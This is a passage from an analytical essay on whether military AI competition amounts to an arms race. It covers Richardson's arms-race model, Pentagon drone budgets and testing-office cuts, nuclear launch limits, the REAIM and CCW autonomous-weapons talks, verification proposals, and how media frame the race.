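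Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the risk of losing control. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this. In its model, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety rises with its lead, and a large enough lead makes it completely safe. But a leader with a narrow lead is very dangerous, and a rival that learns of the plan has a strong reason to keep the lead narrow. The *Triple Risk* paper also casts doubt on three assumptions Aschenbrenner has to make, which are that China would not attack first, that it would accept an American regime, and that Washington would still want one after winning.

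The paper recommends sharing safety research even without an agreement, as the United States did during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It also argues that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and warns, as Arbel and Tokson do, that talk of a race could start one. In an assurance game, such talk can push a rival's estimate past the tipping point even if nobody has changed their plans.

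A state can also make itself harder to hurt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster instead of trying to win or slow the race. It would do this by making its AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's. These measures would lower L in the worked game. If L fell from 7 to 4.5, a state facing r = 5 would do better to restrain itself even if its rival raced, so it wouldn't need to trust or inspect that rival.

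## Whether rivals are speeding up and testing less

A state can have every reason to race and still fail to, because its legislature won't pay or its factories can't deliver. Step four of the argument is that rivals do speed up in response to each other, and that their haste makes military AI less safe. Most of the evidence on both claims is American, since the United States publishes much more about its budgets and weapons tests than China or Russia does.

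### How to recognise a reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who also studied the causes of war, wrote the best-known equation for an arms race in the 1930s:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

In this equation, x is the size of a state's arsenal, y is the size of its rival's, and dx/dt is how fast x grows. The state's reaction to its rival's arms is stronger when k is larger, and the burden of its own arms holds it back more when a is larger. The last term, g, stands for every other reason to arm, such as an old grievance. The rival has an equation of the same form.

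If two identical states have k = 0.2, a = 0.4 and g = 10, with arsenals measured in billions of dollars, each builds up to $50 billion and stops, because 0.2 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 + 10 = 0. If neither reacted to the other, k would be 0 and each would stop at $25 billion. If k were 0.4 or more, the two arsenals would never stop growing.

The first claim in step four requires k to be above zero for military AI. To show that, a researcher would need many years of figures for both countries, in which growth in one arsenal regularly comes before faster growth in the other. Simultaneous growth isn't enough, because the same event can raise g in both countries. If a company releases a much better model, the American and Chinese militaries may both want one like it, and both will spend more even if each ignores the other.

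### What the spending figures show

Military AI is too new, and spending on it too hard to measure, for a test like that. A reliable worldwide total would require governments to define AI in the same way and disclose their secret budgets. An analyst who adds up drone budgets, for instance, will count airframes and batteries for drones that people fly by hand. Two estimates made in good faith could easily differ several-fold.

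China's published defence budget has no line for AI. Researchers have studied PLA purchasing notices only from 2023 and 2024, too short a period to show whether the PLA sped up after any American decision.

The American figures are more detailed. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the request for drones and defences against them in the 2027 financial year. Most of the money, $54.6 billion, would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The group received $225.9 million in 2026, so its budget would grow about 240-fold.

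Actual spending on drones would grow much less than that. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request brings all unmanned efforts, including maintenance and training, under coordinated oversight for the first time. So some of the increase is probably money the armed services already spent under other headings. The money also isn't all for AI, because the request combines autonomy with drone platforms and "contested logistics", which means supplying forces under attack (DefenseScoop, 2026).

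Congress may not provide most of this money. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion of its proposed $1.5 trillion budget to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate pass a budget bill. Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that by June, senators who write the defence budget doubted that another such bill would pass.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its draft bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, about a twelfth of the Pentagon's figure. This total may not cover every drone in the bill. It includes an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, which the committee added to put more of this work into the regular budget. That would still be a very large increase over 2026.

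Even money that Congress has approved can take a long time to reach a factory. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The committee also calculates that its bill would put defence spending at 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average. In Richardson's terms, the burden of arms is still fairly light, so it is unlikely to be holding the United States back.

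### A new command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. He promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history", as quoted in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026). Each armed service will set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

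The schedule for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is tight. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November by Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project. They plan to send President Trump a choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command working by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires a law, but West and Strasiser write that if Congress doesn't pass one, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

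The command is good evidence that the Pentagon wants to move faster, but weaker evidence that it is reacting to a rival. The mission statement that Vincent quotes names no rival. It mentions cheap unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", and the Pentagon could have learned the value of both from Ukraine or Iran rather than from China.

Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where English archers with longbows beat a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent points out that France won the war.

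### Reactions to rivals and other causes

American policymakers sometimes cite rivals when explaining their decisions. In the explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee justifies its spending by pointing to the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which it calls "increasingly aligned". But it also mentions low stocks of munitions and says the military has been slow to learn from recent wars. That passage cites no Chinese AI programme, so it does not show the committee reacting to a particular Chinese weapon. Breaking Defense (2026) gives a slightly more specific case. The autonomous warfare group took over Replicator, a programme begun under President Biden to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific, where China is the most likely opponent.

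The clearest reactions involve particular weapons. In a Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) reports that LUCAS, the cheap attack drone that American forces used against Iran, is a reverse-engineered copy of Iran's Shahed. China is reportedly training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", including ways to corrupt an enemy's data. An analyst who looked only at AI budgets would miss this response to other countries' AI.

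Russia and Ukraine, which are at war, react to each other much faster. Each side jams the radio links of the other's drones. Ukrainian units have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, and with software that keeps a drone on course after it loses its link. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the strikes are still not very precise.

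One Ukrainian company sells its guidance module for $300. If a drone costs $700 without the module, and the true rates are in the middle of those ranges, the cost per drone that reaches its target falls from about $4,700 to about $1,300. Ukraine would want the module even if Russia had no AI, because the module defeats jamming. A rival's actions can therefore speed up military AI even if the two sides are not competing over AI.

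Commercial progress is another cause. Venture capital investment in defence technology grew from $7 billion a year a decade ago to nearly $50 billion in 2025, according to Steckler. The Pentagon's target of fielding new models within 30 days of their release also ties its pace to American companies' release dates. Hegseth set the target because of a race, but even if the PLA stopped work, the target would still require the Pentagon to field a new model whenever OpenAI or Google released one.

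Technology companies stand to gain from lobbying that stresses an AI race, while other companies and their workers stand to gain from lobbying to keep older weapons. Members of both parties have lobbied for years to keep the Littoral Combat Ship, a troubled class of warship, because it supports thousands of jobs. Lawmakers have also repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, an older drone, when it wanted to spend the money on one better suited to jamming. These cases show that lobbying affects what the military buys, but they don't show whether it increases or reduces the total effort on AI.

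### Small wars as a driver

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes how wars that don't pit great powers directly against each other serve as testing grounds for military AI, with great powers then copying what seems to work. Studies of American and Chinese rivalry tend to overlook this. In 2024 there were 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since the count began in 1946. According to the paper, such wars are likely to accelerate competition in military AI, but it gives no estimate of how much. It also leaves open whether faster competition would make a great-power war more likely, which depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

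Iran, for example, designed the Shahed drone, Russia has used it on a large scale in Ukraine, and the United States copied it and sent the copies to Iran. A Ukrainian company with a British partner came first in the opening phase of a Pentagon competition for more than $1 billion in drone contracts. Its drone scored 99.3 out of 100, over ten points more than the runner-up. The drone was a fibre-optic model flown by a person, so the Pentagon had learned more about cheap drones than about AI from the war in Ukraine.

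Small wars make it harder to measure how great powers react to each other. When the American and Chinese militaries both study Ukraine and both buy drones, each may be reacting to the war and not to its rival. That would raise g, the term in each country's equation for motives other than the rival's arms. But each may also hurry because it sees the other learning, which would be a reaction in Richardson's sense, and budget figures would look much the same in either case.

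### Fewer people overseeing weapons tests

The second claim in step four is easier to check in one respect, because the United States has made large, well-documented cuts to the office that oversees weapons tests. That office, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether the armed services have tested their weapons realistically and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests.

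On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. A critical letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), puts the office's original size at 126 and doesn't mention the partial recovery.

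The office also cut its list of programmes to oversee from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had about three programmes for each civilian position before the staff cuts and nearly six just afterwards. With 45 positions, it would have just under four. Most of the extra workload per person would then be gone, but partly because the office oversees 92 fewer programmes.

The office's staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, which they said raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Many of their colleagues had just lost their jobs, so they had reason to stress the damage, but GAO itself concluded that the office had less capacity to do its work.

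They also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts using that route, according to the Office of Senator Warren. By the end of July the Pentagon had taken the office's unclassified annual reports off its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether weapons are failing.

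None of this shows that a particular AI system became less safe. The office oversees all kinds of weapons, and the armed services still run the tests. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. Two former directors of testing were more worried, and Steckler quotes their warning about "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

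It is also unclear how much competition with a rival motivated these changes. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that redundant functions were affecting the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems". He also expected to save more than $300 million a year, so cost was a motive as well as speed. The link to a rival is stronger in the January 2026 memo, in which Hegseth set up a board to waive testing requirements and described military AI as a race.

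For AI, the testing capacity the Pentagon hasn't built may be a bigger problem than what it has removed. Kane and Chaudhry point out that older military AI did one task and stayed the same, so the results of one round of tests could stay valid for years. Language models do many tasks and change constantly. The Pentagon has cleared more companies to supply them for its classified networks, but has not expanded its testing staff and facilities to match. Trump called for reliable and controllable AI in his June memorandum, but did not name an office to ensure it or direct any money to the work.

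There is less evidence from other countries. China and Russia don't publish audits like GAO's. Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve unmanned systems from one or two years before the full-scale invasion to as little as two weeks. It is plainly rushing because of an enemy, so it is a better example of haste under pressure than any of the US examples. Yet the risk may be acceptable, because most of the drones are cheap and have human pilots. As one soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That is enough when a $500 drone fails to take off, but it doesn't help civilians whom an autonomous weapon has already attacked.

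### The case against the old process

Slow procedures were already endangering American troops before the cuts. In Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand mines, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths, according to Steckler, who doesn't say how much of the delay was due to testing. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the Pentagon's haste but call many of the barriers it removed "long overdue for removal".

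There is also evidence that the Pentagon tested in the wrong way. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren cites a December 2025 GAO report, which found that the policies for most weapons spending largely left out good practices such as involving testers early. Flaws are much cheaper to fix during design than after production has begun. By August 2026 the Pentagon had acted on none of the report's 13 recommendations, according to the letter. It had also made its testing office smaller.

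More testing doesn't always produce a better weapon. In 2012, the Navy gave Northrop Grumman a contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. The helicopter flew a year later, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents still grounded the fleet in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

Rushing a weapon's development can delay it. THAAD, an American missile defence system, repeatedly failed tests in the 1990s, and its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The Army did not field it until 2008. During the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

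Troops may also refuse to use a system they don't trust. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI software update because of doubts about relying on it in combat. If commanders often do this, testing less to get AI into service sooner could leave more of it unused.

### Eight barriers to American adoption

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives the strongest evidence that the military is not racing ahead with AI. The study uses autonomous drones as its main case and groups the obstacles to moving faster into eight categories.

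| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices do about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | The Army spent a decade pairing helicopters with Shadow drones, which some units left at home when they went to war |
| Bureaucracy | One office managed the Switchblade attack drone as an aircraft and another managed it as a munition |
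| Politics | Congress keeps older systems alive |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals |
| Testing | The Fire Scout took six years to go from first flight to clearance for operations |
| Integration | Units received Replicator's drones without guidance on how to use them |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire |

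These barriers combined in the Pentagon's Replicator program. In 2023 the Pentagon announced that it would field several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but by the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so it would use up even 900 in less than two and a half hours.

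Money would remove only some of the barriers. American law limits the use of Chinese parts in weapons, and one manufacturer told a reporter that this makes drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build in the United States. That sounds like an exaggeration, but American manufacturers do depend on China for parts such as batteries.

The LUCAS drone was an exception to the Pentagon's slow progress on drones. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and American forces were using its drone in combat less than a year later. Software can spread faster than drones because nobody has to manufacture each copy, so the slow progress on drones is a poor guide to how quickly the Pentagon can adopt a targeting system like Maven or a new language model.

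Steckler wants the United States to adopt military AI faster, but thinks some barriers should stay. The study recommends more testing staff, along with specialists who try to fool autonomous systems as an enemy would. It also warns against handing decisions to use force over to AI merely to save time. A major war would probably remove many political and bureaucratic obstacles within weeks, but it would not fix the shortage of factories and parts.

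This gap between plans and weapons complicates Richardson's equation, in which states react to the arms a rival has. Chinese planners can read about a $54.6 billion request and a new four-star command long before they can count more American drones. If they respond to the announcements, China could speed up because of weapons that the United States has not managed to build.

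## Where governments have accepted limits

When a state accepts a limit on military AI, it gives up the benefits of the forbidden system, so its agreements are evidence of where it thinks the threats outweigh the gains. That evidence is stronger when the limit is binding and rules out something useful. Governments have accepted very few limits of this kind. They have come closest with nuclear weapons, where nearly all the practitioners in the IST survey wanted only humans to decide.

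### Nuclear launch decisions

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, and it does not define human control or set up any way to check it. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a broader document on military AI at a summit in Seoul, so it evidently saw the nuclear question differently.

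The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer limit in its June 2026 draft of the defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The ban will become law only if both houses of Congress pass it.

The same draft sets much looser limits on conventional weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the draft's ban on using AI to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a vague phrase from Directive 3000.09. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The senators therefore put AI's advantages ahead of its threats for most uses other than nuclear launches, where they put the threat first.

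Automating a launch decision brings little benefit and could start a nuclear war through a software error. A faster launch does not stop missiles that are already on their way, so its main value is to deter an attack by making retaliation more certain. A country with submarines hidden at sea can already retaliate after an attack, and its leaders do not have to decide within minutes.

If automation raised a country's chance of being able to retaliate from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the increase would hardly deter an attacker who had already accepted a 99 per cent chance of retaliation. If it also brought a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year, that chance would reach about 5 per cent over 50 years.

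Falling behind in automating launch decisions also matters much less than falling behind in targeting software. If China automated its launch decisions, the United States would be in more danger, but automating its own would add a second source of accidents without removing the first. Each country is better off keeping humans in control whatever the other does. Because neither has to trust the other, the lack of inspections in the Lima statement does little harm.

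This reasoning depends on nuclear forces being able to survive an attack, and AI could make that less likely. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes Chinese analysts' fears that American AI could find China's land- and sea-based launchers and improve American missile defences. A country that expects to lose its missiles in the first minutes of a war has a stronger reason to launch quickly, and perhaps to automate launches.

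The limits also cover only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Yuan reports that China is interested in AI for early warning and command in both its conventional and nuclear forces. If early-warning software reported an attack that wasn't happening and a president ordered a launch in response, the order would comply with both the Lima statement and the Senate draft because a human had made the decision.

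Nuclear-armed states are also unwilling to make their practice an obligation. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS. Most of these states have said that humans will stay in control, so they appear to object more to other countries setting the limit than to the limit itself.

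### Three summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits to agree on principles for all kinds of military AI. Each summit has produced a legally non-binding document that states can endorse. RSIS compares the support for these documents.

| Summit | Document | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | yes | yes |
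| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, 40 by late February | no | no |

Fewer than half of the 85 countries that attended in A Coruña signed, even counting those that added their names late. The document contains 20 principles. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, lists among them human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. States would also share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

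Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves when their adversaries might not. He said the speed of Russia and China made it urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

The prisoner's dilemma fits a binding treaty better than it fits Pathways to Action. A state that signed the document could ignore it if a rival did, so signing carried little military risk. Governments that would accept restrictions if they could count on their adversaries to do the same are also in a situation closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma.

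Some of the reluctance had little to do with AI. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies made countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions worries that the United States might annex Greenland. But Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, said some states were also uncomfortable with policies more concrete than those in the earlier documents.

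China's delegate, Li Chijiang, repeated the country's calls for human control of weapons and an end to the pursuit of "absolute military advantage". Li also said China would keep integrating AI into its military, stay out of an arms race and be open about its policies. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, attributed China's refusal to sign to the vagueness of terms like "responsible use" and the risk that the rules would entrench Western dominance. Jin added that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it, which matches the hope of using a technological shift to overtake rivals.

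Jin also suggests that the United States refused because it feared rules would slow its deployment and erode its lead, and because it did not want to write them with China. A Beijing newspaper is not a neutral source on American motives, but the explanation is consistent with the emphasis on speed in Hegseth's memo of the previous month.

Neither country can have refused to sign solely because it objected to the principles. In his June memorandum, Trump asked for similar testing and control, and Li endorsed human control at the summit. Both governments seem willing to announce such principles on their own, so their refusal is better evidence of who they think should make the rules than of how they rank AI's dangers.

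The summit also avoided the more demanding proposals from a commission that the REAIM process had set up. The final document reflects two of the five main recommendations the commission made in September 2025, those on legal and ethical principles and on national policies to keep humans responsible. It omits a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts.

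No country had offered to host a fourth summit by the time the third closed. UNIDIR (2026) says the summits are at an "inflection point" because the United Nations now holds its own discussions on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolutions that began those discussions, so the two efforts are not really rivals.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. It has five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and many states want a sixth on autonomous ones. Members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

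Support for new rules on AI weapons looked strong before CCW members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject on 29 October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 30 days spread over two years.

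Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Britain did not join the 50 states that called for a timetable. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia repeated that existing law is enough, while most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

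The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, and the proposal grew weaker through the night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the changes. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and other reports give the same outcome.

On Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite define. Supporters of a treaty then proposed an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. By about two in the morning, the draft no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding, but under it states would still "negotiate" one that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate",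 and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

The agreement gives a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to write an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. States have yet to decide whether it will be binding and what, if anything, it will forbid. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work ahead should establish which weapons international law forbids and which it allows with regulation (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)).

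Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The experts could still write a complete treaty, since the word "elaborate" doesn't rule that out, but they will need consensus again to adopt one.

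A decision by consensus is poor evidence of what most governments think, because it reflects the wishes of the most reluctant ones. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, but many of them have no advanced weapons to give up. The support of France, Germany and Italy for negotiations is stronger evidence, because all three have large defence industries.

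The result is also weaker evidence of the United States' position than of Russia's. Because Russia objected to each stronger text, the United States never had to show whether it would have blocked one alone. But it had argued from the start for voluntary norms, which would leave each state the final say over its own weapons.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Campaigners did this with anti-personnel landmines, which a separate treaty banned in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which had accepted the ban for years, decided to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers could also lose members that feel threatened by a state outside it.

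Delay may also make a ban harder for governments to accept. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike on their own have been used only in select cases so far. If armies come to rely on such drones by 2028, they will give up much more under a ban than they would now. Automated nuclear launch is easier to renounce partly because no army depends on it.

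### Why limits on software are hard to verify

Limits on drone autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count the missiles, but a photograph of a drone doesn't show whether its software waits for a person's approval before it attacks. The same drone may be able to work either way, depending on a setting, and its owner can load new software after inspectors leave.

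Examining the software wouldn't settle the matter either. A model that recognises targets consists of millions of numbers, and inspectors can't tell how it will behave by reading them, as they might with a list of instructions. They can test the model, but it may behave differently in conditions they didn't try.

Human control is hard to observe even when everyone is honest. An officer who studies a target for ten minutes and one who approves it after two seconds both press the same button. A treaty could require a human decision for every strike and still permit hurried approval like that described by Bloomberg's sources after Minab.

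Inspections could also expose military secrets. An enemy with access to a target-recognition model could try thousands of camouflage patterns against it and keep the ones that worked. Jin says this secrecy is an obstacle for both the United States and China, as is each country's fear that the other would sign and then cheat. Jin also says that AI changes much faster than diplomats can write rules.

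### Proposals for checking compliance

Vaynman and Volpe suggest distinct military hardware, which would give inspectors something physical to look at. A drone without a computer powerful enough to recognise targets couldn't choose one. But the small computer that keeps a Ukrainian drone on course under jamming can also pick out a tank, and an army under heavy jamming would be reluctant to do without it.

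Another approach is to keep records of each attack. The Senate committee's draft would require autonomous systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and would create a central store of reports on failures and near misses. These records are meant for American overseers rather than foreign inspectors. Even the domestic checks may be weak, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

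The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that records like these could support a treaty without exposing every secret. After each strike, a military would store the sensor data and the operator's order, run them through a formula that produces a short code, and give inspectors only the code. If inspectors later questioned a strike, the military would show them that one record, and they would run the formula again. Any change to the record would produce a different code, so the military couldn't rewrite it without inspectors noticing.

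Inspectors could also check records at random. If 1 strike in 100 broke the rules, checking 50 records would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding a violation, and checking 200 would have an 87 per cent chance. Even the smaller check could be useful. If a state puts the chance that its rival is cheating at 40 per cent and the 50 records turn out clean, it should lower its estimate to about 29 per cent. In the assurance game with r = 5, that makes restraint the better choice, because the chance of cheating is now below the tipping point of one in three.

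These figures assume that the rival registers every strike and doesn't falsify the data before producing the code. States also want reassurance before a war, but most of the records would be created during one. That is when a military is least likely to admit inspectors. Exercises could supply some records in peacetime, though a state would know to behave well in them.

A treaty could instead limit aspects of autonomous weapons' use that outsiders can observe. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Investigators could sometimes tell from a strike's victims and wreckage that such a weapon had been used, though they would still have to show that no human chose the target. Limits on where autonomous weapons may operate would be easier to check, because a rival can use ships and radar to detect a drone in a forbidden area without knowing how its software works.

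Less formal measures require less trust. UNIDIR mentions an unofficial dialogue on AI and security between Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington, and discussions of confidence-building measures, which are steps to reduce suspicion between rivals. Experts in such talks could agree on what each country means by human control, which Biden and Xi left undefined. But they can't inspect anything, and neither government has to follow their advice.

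## Whether researchers call it an arms race, and whether they are right

Many researchers call the competition over military AI an arms race, but several who have examined the phrase closely conclude that it doesn't fit military AI as a whole. Some of them accept it, at least partly, for autonomous weapons.

### Who uses the phrase

Haner and Garcia (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, apply the term "arms race" to autonomous weapons and name the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the top competitors. Their list is closer to a ranking of developers than a list of rivals, because the United States, South Korea and the EU are allies or partners of one another. That year PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, saw "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race" in the weapons seven countries were developing, according to Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons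 race* (2019).

Other writers use the phrase more broadly. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, examines how AI changes what makes a country militarily powerful, including its industrial strength. Kreps and colleagues describe a race to artificial general intelligence, which would affect far more than weapons. Eslami and colleagues reject the idea of a single AI arms race but describe "AI-assisted arms races" in areas such as nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare.

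Two researchers can agree that there is an AI arms race and have different competitions in mind. Diehl and Lambach (2022) try to separate these competitions in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, a German essay whose title roughly means "(not) an AI arms race". They consider the phrase plainly wrong for the worldwide competition over AI as a general technology. They think superintelligence could start a real arms race, but they considered it far off. They see elements of an arms race in the proper sense only in autonomous weapons. Their judgement about superintelligence dates from before ChatGPT and should carry little weight now.

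Nobody seems to have published a representative count of how many researchers call the competition an arms race. Counting titles would not provide one, because the phrase can appear in a title even when the researcher rejects it. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), by Paul Scharre, is subtitled "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race" but argues that the arms race narrative reflects "a mistaken view of the risks from AI". Defense One called a 2025 podcast *Paul Scharre explains the global AI arms race*, though Scharre has said for years that there isn't one.

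Counting recent essays could overstate how many researchers reject the phrase "arms race". *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, by Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026), is a Cambridge University collection with a dozen contributors, including the historian of war Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro. The contributors find fault with the phrase, which is unsurprising because the project that published the collection aims to "challenge the narrative of an AI arms race". Even so, the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of the essays, also titled *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), describes Kono as warning that middle powers lose influence if they are complacent about new technology, which is close to the fear of falling behind.

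### How often the news describes a race

For *Mainframes* (2020), CSET searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for language that describes AI as a competition. The number of articles with such language grew after 2012, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used this language to explain events, while a growing share used it to call for action or to criticise the idea of a race. In the United States, the people most often linked with the calls for action came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

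A year later, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) widened the search to 325 American news sources and found 125,567 articles from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI. About 1.4 per cent described AI as a competition, still more than twice as many as described it as a threat to jobs, a source of great wealth or a route to killer robots. Most of the others were ordinary reporting, such as news of companies' finances.

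These figures don't show how often journalists wrote of an arms race. The software searched for words such as "arms race", "rivalry" and "strategic advantage" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It would have counted a company that advertised its AI as a strategic advantage over other companies, and about 30 per cent of the matches came from three services that distribute press releases. It would also have missed a sentence like "artificial intelligence has become the subject of a global arms race", because the two terms are more than 20 characters apart. How journalists write is also a poor guide to what researchers think.

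### What makes a competition an arms race

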